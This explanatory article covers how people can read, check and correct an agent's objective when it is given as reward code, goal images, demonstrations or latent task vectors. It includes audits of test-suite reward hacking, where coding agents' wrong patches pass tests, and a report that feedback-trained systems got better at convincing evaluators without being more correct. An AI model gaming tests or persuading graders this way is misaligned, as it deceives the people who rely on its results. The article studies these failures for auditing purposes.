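# Human auditability of reward code, goal states, demonstrations and latent task vectors

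## What does it mean to audit an agent's objective?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that acts in a real or simulated environment to achieve an objective people give it. Engineers usually fix the objective before they train the agent, and the trained agent can pursue only that one. Some newer agents take the objective as an input, so people can give them a new one without retraining them. The input may be a short program that scores situations, a description or picture of the situation to reach, a recording of the wanted behaviour, or a list of numbers that another program has computed. Auditing an objective means reading it, checking it against what its owner intended, and correcting it where the two differ. How much of this a person can do depends a good deal on the form the objective takes.

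### States, actions and rewards

Most of these agents are trained with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical scores for what it does. Jeen (2024) describes the standard setup in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the agent picks an action in the environment's current state, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A reward function is the rule that produces these numbers from states (or from states and actions). A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a rollout is one recorded run of a policy. Jeen treats the reward function as defining the task, so changing the reward function changes the task.

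Suppose a warehouse robot can be in four places: a shelf, a patch of wet floor, a dock and an aisle. Its owner wants it at the shelf and off the wet floor, and doesn't care about the other two places. The intended rewards are +1 for the shelf, −1 for the wet floor, and 0 for the dock and the aisle.

The robot seeks a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards counted for less:

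return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a future reward is worth now. If γ is 0.9, a run that goes from dock to aisle to shelf and ends there earns 0 + 0 + 0.81, or 0.81. A run that crosses the wet floor on the way earns 0 − 0.9 + 0.81, or −0.09, so the robot takes the aisle. The −1 penalty is the only part of the reward that reflects the owner's concern about the wet floor, and without it both routes earn 0.81.

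### Agents that take their objective as an input

Training an agent for a single task builds the reward function into its policy. A new reward function therefore requires retraining from scratch, as Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* Other agents accept a limited family of tasks. For example, an agent trained to reach any goal state can accept a new goal, but it cannot use a reward function that gives graded scores across the environment.

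A zero-shot agent trains without any set task. When someone later gives it an objective, it acts on that objective at once, with no further training. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) also rule out planning after the objective is given, and observe that nobody has settled how much other computation "zero-shot" allows.

Touati and colleagues note that, in principle, one could list every possible reward function, up to some precision, and learn a policy for each in advance. If each of the four places in the warehouse could carry only a reward of −1, 0 or +1, there would be 81 reward functions, few enough for a computer to work through. A humanoid robot has hundreds of numbers in its state, so its list would be far too long. Practical methods instead represent each task by a list of numbers, called a latent task vector, and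 train one policy that takes the vector as an input. During training, the system draws task vectors at random, and the policy practises on the reward function that each one implies. In the tests by Touati and colleagues, the best such method reached 85% of the performance of agents that had trained on the rewards for each task. Two years later, in *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran a single policy of this kind on a real humanoid robot, which walked, danced and held poses on request.

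After correcting a single-task agent's reward function, an overseer has to train the agent again. If an agent takes its objective as an input, the overseer can give it a corrected one immediately. But a bad objective can also take effect immediately, so the overseer's only chance to catch the error is before the agent acts.

### Four forms of objective

*Reward code* is a reward function written as a short program that people can read. Engineers used to write it by hand, and language models now write much of it. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes Eureka, a system in which a language model reads the simulator's source code and a task description, writes a reward function, and revises it after reading a summary of how training went. Its functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Eureka uses the code to train a policy, so the finished agent never takes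 the code as an input. In Language to Rewards, another system in the survey, the code goes straight to a controller that plans its movements to score well. Either way, what the agent gets from the code is a number for each state. For the warehouse the code could be this:

```
def reward(place):
    if place == "shelf":
        return 1
    if place == "wet floor":
        return -1
    return 0
```

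A *goal state* or *goal image* is a description or picture of the situation the agent should reach. It doesn't specify how to get there. A person may compose it, photograph it or select it from recorded data. Li and colleagues took target poses for their humanoid from a set of states and discarded the velocities, so each goal specified only the positions of the limbs. In the warehouse, a photograph of the robot at the shelf would be equivalent to rewards of +1, 0, 0 and 0, which omit the penalty.

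A *demonstration* is a recorded example of the wanted behaviour, from which the agent infers its objective. Someone performs the task or steers the robot through it, and the agent receives the sequence of states, often without the actions that produced them. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) used motion-capture data in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, and they warn that such data may contain noise and artefacts and that its movements do not generally serve a purpose. The warehouse owner would record a run from dock to aisle to shelf, and the recording would not show the wet floor.

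People rarely write a *latent task vector* themselves. An encoder, a trained network that turns a state, image or recording into a list of numbers, usually produces it. Tirinzoni and colleagues compute the same kind of vector from any of three inputs: a sample of states with their rewards, a goal state, or a demonstration. The warehouse robot would receive a row of decimals, none of them labelled "shelf" or "wet floor".

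Some task vectors have no readable original. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) considers rewards that nobody can write down beforehand, such as a user's live feedback or the price of electricity. The agent tries out vectors and uses the rewards it observes to find one that fits. Other vectors start from a readable original but are later changed. When Li and colleagues fixed a 4 kg weight to their robot's torso, the vector computed from a one-legged pose led to a collision within five seconds. Without changing the network, they searched in simulation for a better vector, which kept the robot balanced for over 15 seconds. Because an optimiser produced the new vector, the picture of the pose no longer fully explains it.

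### Readable code and an opaque vector in one system

Most zero-shot methods first encode the reward function as a task vector, as Bagot and colleagues explain, and the policy receives only the vector. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the system scores a sample of states with the reward function and fits a vector to the scores by linear regression. A system can therefore contain both readable reward code and an opaque task vector that steers the agent.

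This matters mainly because the conversion is often inexact, as Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*. The vector can reproduce a reward function perfectly only if the function is a weighted sum of the features that the network has learned, and many reward functions are not. The usual fit also favours the majority of states, so it can underestimate the rewards of a few high-reward states and overestimate those of low-reward states.

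The task vector also depends on which states are sampled to compute it. Li and colleagues took one reward function for raising the arms, computed vectors from different samples, and got visibly different behaviours. They present this variety as a strength, but it means that an auditor who approves one piece of code is approving several vectors that nobody has inspected. With another of their reward functions, a few runs scored very badly, which they tentatively attribute to inferring the vector from a small sample. They call reward functions intuitive for human users, which is fair if it refers only to the code the user writes.

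### Reading, checking and correcting

A person can read an objective if they can state what it rewards from the objective alone. In an example from *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the language model GPT-5 wrote a reward function for a simulated walker without seeing the benchmark's own function. It used the same three quantities as the benchmark's function (forward speed, uprightness and torso height) but combined them differently in three respects. Anyone who can program can find these differences by comparing the two functions.

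The word "interpretable" sometimes refers to a weaker property than auditability. Li and colleagues call their space of task vectors interpretable because vectors for similar movements lie close together and a point between two vectors yields an intermediate movement. This helps a person sort vectors, but it doesn't show what reward any one of them assigns to the wet floor.

Checking an objective means comparing it with what its owner intended. Automatic tests cover only part of this. The pipeline in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) runs each generated function and checks that the output has the right type and shape. A warehouse function with swapped signs, which rewards the robot for standing on the wet floor, would pass. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the code should compile, run and accurately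 reflect the original intent. A computer can check the first two requirements, but judging the third takes someone who knows what the owner meant.

An auditor also has to work out the consequences of the rewards. Suppose a pallet blocks the aisle, so that the only way to the shelf crosses the wet floor, and the robot can stay at the shelf and collect +1 at every step from then on. Crossing now earns −0.9 + 8.1, or 7.2, while waiting at the dock earns 0, so the robot crosses. The −1 discourages crossing but doesn't rule it out, so an owner who meant to prohibit it has the wrong code, even though every line looks right. Different numbers can also lead to the same behavior. Multiplying all four rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, a general fact that Tirinzoni and colleagues rely on when they rescale their vectors. An auditor who compares numbers one by one can therefore miss a real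 error or report a false one.

Correcting an objective means removing the discrepancy without changing the rest. In the code, the owner can change −1 to −10. Crossing then earns −9 + 8.1, or −0.9, so the robot waits at the dock. A larger reward at the shelf could make the robot cross again, because the code still only penalizes crossing and doesn't forbid it. With a demonstration, the owner has to record another run and hope that the agent learns the right lesson from it. A task vector has no entry for the wet floor, and changing any one of its numbers will usually shift the implied reward in several places.

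### Two gaps

An agent can do the wrong thing because the stated objective differs from the intended one, or because what the agent pursues differs from the stated one. In 2018 DeepMind separated the ideal specification (the "wishes"), the design specification (the "blueprint") and the revealed specification (the "behaviour"), in work summarised by Analytics India Magazine. The first failure is a gap between wishes and blueprint, and the second is a gap between blueprint and behaviour.

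Researchers use the term goal misspecification for a mismatch between the objective an agent is given and what people want it to do. Auditing aims to find such mismatches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. A warehouse owner who forgets to mention the wet floor when specifying the agent's objective also creates a mismatch.

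An agent's behaviour can depart from its specified objective even when the specification is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that learn a goal that works in training, then competently pursue it in new situations where it is wrong. In the standard example, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* retells, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, even though the reward had always been for the coin. A warehouse robot could fail in the same way if its target shelf had always stood at the end of the aisle during training, and reading the reward code would not reveal the problem. Behaviour can also depart from a correct specification because the agent is incompetent or because the code was badly converted into a task vector.

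Sources disagree about how to classify underspecified objectives, which several behaviours satisfy equally well, including some unwanted ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats underspecification as a cause of goal misgeneralisation, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists it as a frequent cause of misspecification. Both discuss objectives used in training, where the agent fills in whatever the training data left open. When a person gives the objective to a finished agent, misspecification fits better. For example, an owner who supplies only a photograph of the shelf has left the wet floor out of the objective, and can correct this by specifying more.

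*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* stresses that both gaps can occur at once. Behaviour alone may not show which one caused a failure. If the robot is standing on the wet floor, the owner may have left out the penalty, the conversion may have lost it, or the policy may have failed to act on it. Editing the code fixes only the owner's omission. If the conversion lost the penalty, the robot needs a better vector, and if the policy fails to act on a correct vector, it probably needs more training.

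## What can be learned by reading and testing reward code?

The warehouse function has three possible outputs, and anyone who can program can check it at a glance. Reward code for a real robot usually combines several measured quantities in one formula, which takes more work to check. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues print a typical example, which the language model GPT-4 wrote for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. Rewritten as ordinary arithmetic, its final version is this:

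```
def reward(misalignment, gap, speed):
    rotation = exp(-30 * misalignment)
    closeness = exp(-10 * gap)
    if speed > 0.5:
        penalty = exp(-5 * (speed - 0.5))
    else:
        penalty = 0
    return 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * closeness - 0.2 * penalty
```

Misalignment runs from 0 (the target orientation) to 1, the gap is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and the speed is how fast the object rotates.

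The first line shows that the function receives only three numbers, so the reward cannot depend on how hard the fingers press, how much energy the hand uses or how long it takes. An owner who cares about any of these can see from this line that it is missing. The last line gives the sign and weight of each term. Each exponential lies between 0 and 1, so orientation can add at most 0.5, closeness can add at most 0.3, and the penalty can subtract at most 0.2.

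The penalty is wrong because it shrinks as the object spins faster, when it should grow. It is 0.2 just above the threshold speed of 0.5, 0.016 at a speed of 1, and almost zero at a speed of 2. A hand already over the threshold can therefore reduce its penalty by spinning the object faster. The original code calls this quantity an angular velocity penalty, and a reader who trusts that name will miss the error. The error may do little harm here, since this term has the smallest weight.

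Another fault is visible only to a reader who knows the mathematics of rotation, even though the function is short and clearly written. The original computes the misalignment from quaternions, which describe an orientation with four numbers. Flipping the signs of all four gives the same orientation, but the formula then returns the largest possible misalignment.

### How language models write reward code

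Eureka produced this function through an iterative search. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one and grades the policies by a separate measure of success, such as the share of attempts in which the object reaches its target. GPT-4 then revises the best candidate using the training summary. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds.

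The summary lists how each component of the reward changed during training. When Ma and colleagues reduced the summary to the overall success measure, the average score on their nine locomotion and manipulation tasks from one benchmark fell by 28.6%. The full summary would also help an auditor, because it shows which terms a policy earns its reward from. Comparing the code with an expert's reward function helps less, because most of Eureka's functions correlated only weakly with the human-written ones they outperformed, and a few correlated negatively.

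*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar system that gives the language model a short hand-written description of the robot and its surroundings instead of the simulator's source code. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated code did about as well as expert code or better. Running each program and returning the error messages to the model cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero.

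Xie and colleagues also let people correct the objective. In one case the instruction was for a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, without specifying which way up. After watching the result, the user asked for the torso to face the other way, and the system rewrote the code and trained a policy that complied. The user saw a video and a learning curve but no code. Ma and colleagues similarly replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments when training a humanoid to run. A large majority of 20 students preferred the resulting gait, although it was slower, to the one produced by Eureka's best automatic reward. People who cannot program can make this kind of correction, but they can object only to what the video shows.

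The review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes five levels of evidence about a generated reward function. The code can have the right format, run without errors, express the intended task, produce the intended behaviour after training, and have a structural guarantee, such as a proof that some of its terms leave the best policy unchanged. Reading the code line by line doesn't always settle whether it expresses the intended task.

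### When every line is right and the sum is wrong

The review warns that a term which looks reasonable alone may do harm in combination with others. Suppose the warehouse owner wants the robot to deliver a parcel. A robot that is still learning will rarely manage a delivery, so the owner also rewards it for having the parcel in its grip:

```
def reward(holding, delivered):
    total = 0
    if holding:
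        total += 1
    if delivered:
        total += 10
    return total
```

Delivery ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.95. Holding the parcel is good and delivering it is ten times as good, so both rules look sensible. Now put the robot at the customer's door with the parcel in its grip. If it delivers immediately, it earns 10. If it holds the parcel forever, it earns

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20.

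If the robot holds the parcel for n steps and then delivers it, it earns 20 − 10 × 0.95ⁿ, which is 10 for n = 0 and about 14 for n = 10. This total rises towards 20 as n grows, so waiting one more step always earns more, and the best policy never delivers.

The owner could raise the delivery reward to 30. Waiting n steps then earns 20 + 10 × 0.95ⁿ, which is highest when n is 0, so the robot delivers at once. But this repair depends on the discount factor: at 0.99, holding the parcel forever is worth 100, and the robot keeps it again. Deleting the reward for holding is safer. The return is then 10 × 0.95ⁿ, and earlier delivery is better at any discount factor between 0 and 1. The drawback is that a robot that has never delivered a parcel gets no signal to pick one up.

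### What the code leaves out

An auditor who has only the code can't tell whether the robot will deliver, because the calculation also used the discount factor and the rule that delivery ends the run, neither of which appears in the function. With a discount factor of 0.8, holding the parcel forever is worth only 5, and the owner's original code works as intended. The length of a time step matters too. A discount factor of 0.95 halves the value of a reward about every 13.5 steps, which is 13.5 seconds for a robot that acts once a second and 1.35 seconds for one that acts ten times a second.

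Researchers often don't fully report all of the following: the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully stated all four. Knox and colleagues had to contact the authors for the missing details of the other nine.

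The reward functions then went through eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What the auditor looks for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, added without a guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers clearly rewarded how to drive; of the 8 examined in detail, none discussed a guarantee |
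| Order of preference | A run that people agree is worse but that earns a higher return | 7 of 9 reward functions failed |
| Risk tolerance | How often the car may crash before staying parked earns more | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour by a trained policy that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases; one car clung to the centre of the track |
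| Missing outcomes | Things people care about that earn nothing, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms that measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair bills | No count |
| Trial and error | Rewards that the designers tuned until the agent behaved well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | A missing reward function, discount factor, ending condition or time step | 9 of 10 papers |

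An auditor can check a reward function's order of preference without running or training an agent. The auditor adds up the rewards for two imaginary runs, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. The totals could be calculated for nine of the ten functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return.

The check on risk tolerance adds a third run, in which the car arrives safely. Suppose a safe trip of 10 km returns 100, a crash halfway returns −50 and staying parked returns 0. A car that completes one trip in three covers 20 km, crashes twice and averages (100 − 50 − 50) / 3, or 0, the same as a parked car. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked if the car averages more than 10 km between crashes. Knox and colleagues calculated this distance for each of the nine published functions and compared it with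 police-reported crashes in the United States. Even under the strictest function, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, and they say it should not be judged by road standards.

One reason to penalise crashes lightly is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start training from a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value. They also object to tuning a reward function until the agent behaves well, because the result may work only with that learning algorithm and training length. They accept such tuning when the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's mind about what the task requires, or when it adjusts only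 hints that the designer keeps separate from the true reward.

### Different code, same behaviour

The warehouse robot still needs a hint about picking up parcels. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which hints are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that reflects how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives an extra reward of

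F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

These extra rewards cancel over a run, except for one term. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, when discounting reduces that loss to γΦ(s′). Only the loss of Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, has no matching gain. The extra rewards therefore change the return of every policy that starts from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward for moving between states preserves the best policy in every environment.

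For the parcel task, let the potential be 1 while the robot holds the parcel and 0 otherwise, and keep the reward of 10 for delivery. The robot then gets +0.95 for picking up the parcel, −0.05 for each further step holding it, and 10 − 1 = 9 for delivering it. Someone comparing this with the plain version, which gives 10 for delivery and nothing else, would find three differences, one of which looks like a mistake because it penalizes the robot for holding the parcel. Yet both versions have the same best policy. The version that gives +1 per step looks closer to the owner's wishes, but the robot never delivers a parcel under it.

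Knox and colleagues illustrate a common loophole with an agent that drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) explains that potential-based shaping rules this out, because the added rewards bring no net gain over any loop of states. If the warehouse robot picks up a parcel and drops it again, it gains 0.95 and then loses 1 on the next step, which is discounted to 0.95, so the two cancel. Single steps around a loop can still give a positive reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so an auditor who looks only at the +0.95 might report a loophole that doesn't exist.

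The guarantee holds only if the potential is 0 in any state that ends the run, because no later step subtracts it (*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). This condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the robot can also end the run by parking while still holding the parcel, and the code leaves the potential at 1. Picking up the parcel and parking straight away then earns about 0.90, while a delivery 50 steps away is worth only 0.77, so the robot parks.

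Software can remove some of these harmless differences before anyone reads the code. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats reward functions that differ only by potential-based shaping as equivalent, and searches among them for one that is easier to inspect. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all changes to a reward function, including shaping, that preserve the best policies.

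### High scores for the wrong behaviour

The evidence so far concerns what an auditor can work out from the code and its settings. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellows programme, examines what happens when a language model writes the code and an agent trains on it. It introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs 14 published reward-design methods, including Eureka and Text2Reward, in one program. The researchers compared six of these methods and two of their own on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function, and most searches trained 40 policies.

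Most of the functions were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. The researchers think this is why extra rounds brought less and less improvement. An auditor's job is easier in one respect, because two successive versions may differ only in a few numbers. But the parcel example shows how much can depend on one number, and automatic checks do little to show which numbers are good. In one round of a button-pressing task, all eight functions Claude wrote passed the checks, but the success rates of the policies trained on them ranged from 0% to 89%.

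Most benchmarks come with a reward function, which the study calls the reference reward. The researchers measured how far the generated functions were from it, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. This distance is 0 when two functions have the same best policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On ten robot-arm tasks, the four methods they measured averaged 0.2 to 0.3, so the language model had recovered much of the reference reward without seeing it. But functions closer to the reference did not produce better policies. The correlation between distance and performance was −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of simpler movement tasks.

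The reference rewards have faults too. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, scores walking by multiplying terms for upright posture, forward speed up to 1 metre per second and low effort. Of the 67 learned policies for walking and crawling that the study examined, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the training was responsible, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the learned policies. Since no learning algorithm had shaped these two, the fault lies in the reward function. A careful reader could have noticed that none of the walking terms covers steps or the direction the robot faces, but predicting the hopping would have been much harder.

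The raters judged how fully the robot completed its task in each of 257 video clips, and for most clips they also judged how natural the movement looked. The study compared the completion ratings with the benchmark's own scores by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of simple robot-arm tasks; 0.36 on Assistax, where robots help people with care tasks such as feeding; and 0.26 on HumanoidBench.

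The raters scored the robots lower than the benchmark did on HumanoidBench, because they didn't accept the movements as walking or crawling, but higher on Assistax, because a video often doesn't show whether a tool is touching its target. One Assistax policy that was supposed to scratch an itch scored well on the reference reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A viewer can easily miss a force like that, but a line of code can measure it. Reading the code and watching the robot catch different mistakes, so neither can replace the other.

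The study had only two raters, both co-authors. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. They agreed well on completion (0.83) and less well on naturalness (0.54). The correlation for Assistax is very uncertain (95% interval 0 to 0.76), and the one for HumanoidBench comes from only two tasks. The two hand-written policies are better evidence, because their scores come from the reward code itself and most people would agree that hopping backwards is not a normal walk.

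### Test suites as rewards

Agents that write software often train on a different kind of reward code, a set of automatic tests. The agent receives a task, such as a bug report, and earns a reward if its patch, a change to the program, passes the tests. Each test is readable and may well be correct, but a wrong patch can still earn the full reward if nobody wrote a test that catches the error.

Several audits in 2026 measured how often this happens. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with known fixes, and had a language model try to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the known fix on the same inputs, and counted a task as exploitable only if their results differed. Eleven tasks were exploitable. Without this comparison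 the count would have been 14, because on three tasks the only patches that passed were the correct fix.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) used three language models to attack command-line tasks for agents, then had a model judge whether each success was genuine. *Veritas* (2026) damaged correct solutions. For DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, it removed one piece of the known fix and reran the tests. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined patches that agents had submitted and that had passed. One model compared each patch with the written requirements and wrote new tests for anything that looked wrong. A new test counted only if the known fix passed it, the agent's patch failed it, and a second model agreed that the task required the behaviour it checked.

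| Audit | What it counted | Share with a fault | How it confirmed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, weaker attacker | SWE-bench Verified tasks | 11 of 49 (22.4%) | Ran the patch and the known fix on the same inputs |
| Rajan, stronger attacker | The same tasks, attacked three times | 28, 29 and 28 of 49 (57.8% on average) | The same |
| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* | Command-line tasks | 409 of 1,860 (22%) | A model judge; a manual check of 49 tasks found no false positives |
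| *Veritas* | DeepSWE tasks | 36 of 106 (34%) | The damaged fix got full marks |
| Yao and colleagues | Passing patches on five benchmarks | 1,545 of 4,487 (34.4%) | The known fix passes a new test and the patch fails it |

These shares measure different things. Some count exploitable tasks, where a wrong patch can pass, while Yao and colleagues counted wrong patches that did pass. The shares also depend on the strength of the attacker, as Rajan's two rows show, and on the standard of proof, since a patch can differ from the known fix and still be a reasonable solution. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions, the shares fell to 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one. On DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing patches, while Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong ones among 1,344, or 0.9%. The two audits covered different agents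 and patches, and Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it differed on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed. Rajan calls the 0.9% a minimum, and the true share on DeepSWE remains unsettled.

Most of these tasks grade finished agents, so a fault in them distorts a score. Rajan also examined recorded work that developers had used to train agents, where tests determined which patches the agent would learn from. In one training set, 169 of 873 patches behaved differently from the known fix on a case that the task described, and a model reviewer judged 60 of those patches, or 6.9% of the full set, to be wrong. The figures for two other sets were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these verdicts, though a second model reviewing the first set agreed on 56 of the 60.

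### What a correction costs

Changing a number in reward code takes seconds, but retraining a single-task agent takes much longer. The BIRD study used about 2,200 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips for 93 searches on HumanoidBench, or roughly 35 minutes per policy. If the owner also wants a language model to look for a better reward function, that requires a whole search. A single Eureka run took up to a day on eight older Nvidia chips. Language to Rewards and zero-shot agents avoid the retraining, and in Language to Rewards a person can type the next correction.

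Checking a correction to reward code can take more work than writing it. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block wrong patches, but of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the correct fix. Adding those tests to the reward would have punished agents for doing the task properly. In one version of the experiment, a model judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Later, Rajan's system ran every test against both the correct fix and the wrong patch, and it produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set. Model fees were low, at $2.51 for the audit of another training set.

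Human review is slower. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a full overhaul of a benchmark with 731 programming tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the tasks, or about 50 minutes for each one they changed. Whenever they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer checked that it was clear by solving the task from the text alone. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches past the tests on 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and succeeded on 23, so each of those needed another test.

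## What does a goal state or goal image leave unsaid?

An owner who doesn't want to write reward code can give a goal state or goal image to a goal-conditioned agent, one that takes such goals as its input. The owner no longer needs a reward function for each task, because one fixed rule turns every goal into rewards. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, define the rule as follows for a state s and a goal g:

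r(s, g) = 1 if s = g, and 0 otherwise.

The agent can earn the reward of 1 only once. If it arrives after d steps, its return is γᵈ, so in an environment without chance events the best policy takes the shortest route. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a robot that reaches the shelf in two steps gets a return of 0.81, and one that takes three steps gets 0.729.

This rule adds preferences that the owner never stated. Suppose the warehouse robot can reach the shelf in two steps across the wet floor or in three through the aisle. It crosses the wet floor, because arriving in two steps earns 0.81 and arriving in three earns 0.729. If it slips there one time in ten and then never arrives, crossing earns 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 on average, so the two routes tie. In effect, the discount factor makes one step of delay as bad as a 10% risk of complete failure. The owner could change that trade-off with a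 penalty in reward code, but not with a photograph.

With camera images the exact rule is hard to use, since a moving shadow is enough to make two photographs of the same scene differ. Many agents therefore score closeness instead. They run both pictures through an encoder f and try to make the squared distance between the two resulting lists of numbers as small as possible:

cost(s, g) = ‖f(s) − f(g)‖² = (f₁(s) − f₁(g))² + (f₂(s) − f₂(g))² + …

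Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, study LeWorldModel, a planner that uses this formula.

### What a photograph settles

Anyone can look at a goal image and see where each object should end up. If the image shows a parcel on the wrong shelf, the owner will notice without knowing how to program.

*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard task for robots, which is to bring a room into a specified state. It describes an image as a convenient but underspecified way to define that state. An object outside the frame could be anywhere, and a picture of a closed drawer doesn't show whether the scissors belong inside it. A picture also doesn't show how exact the match has to be. A book may be fine anywhere on the table, while a flower has to go into a narrow vase, but the picture shows only one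 position for each.

Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026) say in *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* that goal images are often over-specified. They are also under-specified, because a photograph fixes every visible detail, including those the owner doesn't care about, but leaves out everything the camera can't see.

A goal image also doesn't show the route to the goal or anything invisible, such as force. The simulated care robot that pressed far too hard on a patient's arm could have matched a photograph of a tool resting gently on the skin.

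### Stating conditions instead

Batra and colleagues describe several ways to close these gaps. The owner can take photographs from several positions, chosen to show what a single view hides. The agent can explore the room in its desired state beforehand, and perhaps also in some undesired states, so that it can tell which differences matter. Or the owner can list conditions that must hold at the end:

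```
on(parcel_17, shelf_3)
inside(scanner, drawer_2)
```

The list covers the hidden scanner and leaves out the window blind, so a reader can see that the blind doesn't matter.

| What the owner may care about | One photograph | Conditions on the end state |
|---|---|---|
| Which parcel is on the shelf | Visible, if its label is | Named |
| How exactly it must be placed | Missing | A tolerance for each object |
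| What is in the closed drawer | Missing | Named |
| Whether the blind matters | Missing | Only if it is on the list |
| Whether the robot may cross the wet floor | Missing | Missing |
| Which aim gives way if the robot can't meet both | Missing | Missing, unless the owner adds weights |

Batra and colleagues' scoring penalizes some of the damage an agent might do on the way to its goal, though they take no position on which states it passes through. An agent's score is the share of conditions it meets, and drops to zero if it fails a "do no harm" test. In its simplest form, the test checks that nothing else in the room has moved. It can also limit the forces on objects. The test is for grading the agent, so an owner who wants the agent to try to pass it has to include it in the objective too.

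Even when a goal's conditions are readable, something still has to decide whether they are true. A cup is "on" a table in a different sense than a clock is "on" a wall, and Batra and colleagues accept that a trained network may have to judge such cases. The owner can then read the word "on" but not the test the network uses to decide whether it applies.

The conditions may also have no influence on the agent. Bui and colleagues write precise conditions for a robot that pushes blocks. For instance, the block must end within a set distance of its target, or farther than a set distance from every other block. But the robot learned by imitating people, and these thresholds played no part in its training or evaluation. It receives the name of the task and two points on the camera image, which for a simple move mark the block and its destination. These points show a person which object matters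 much more clearly than a photograph does.

### Which part of the picture counts

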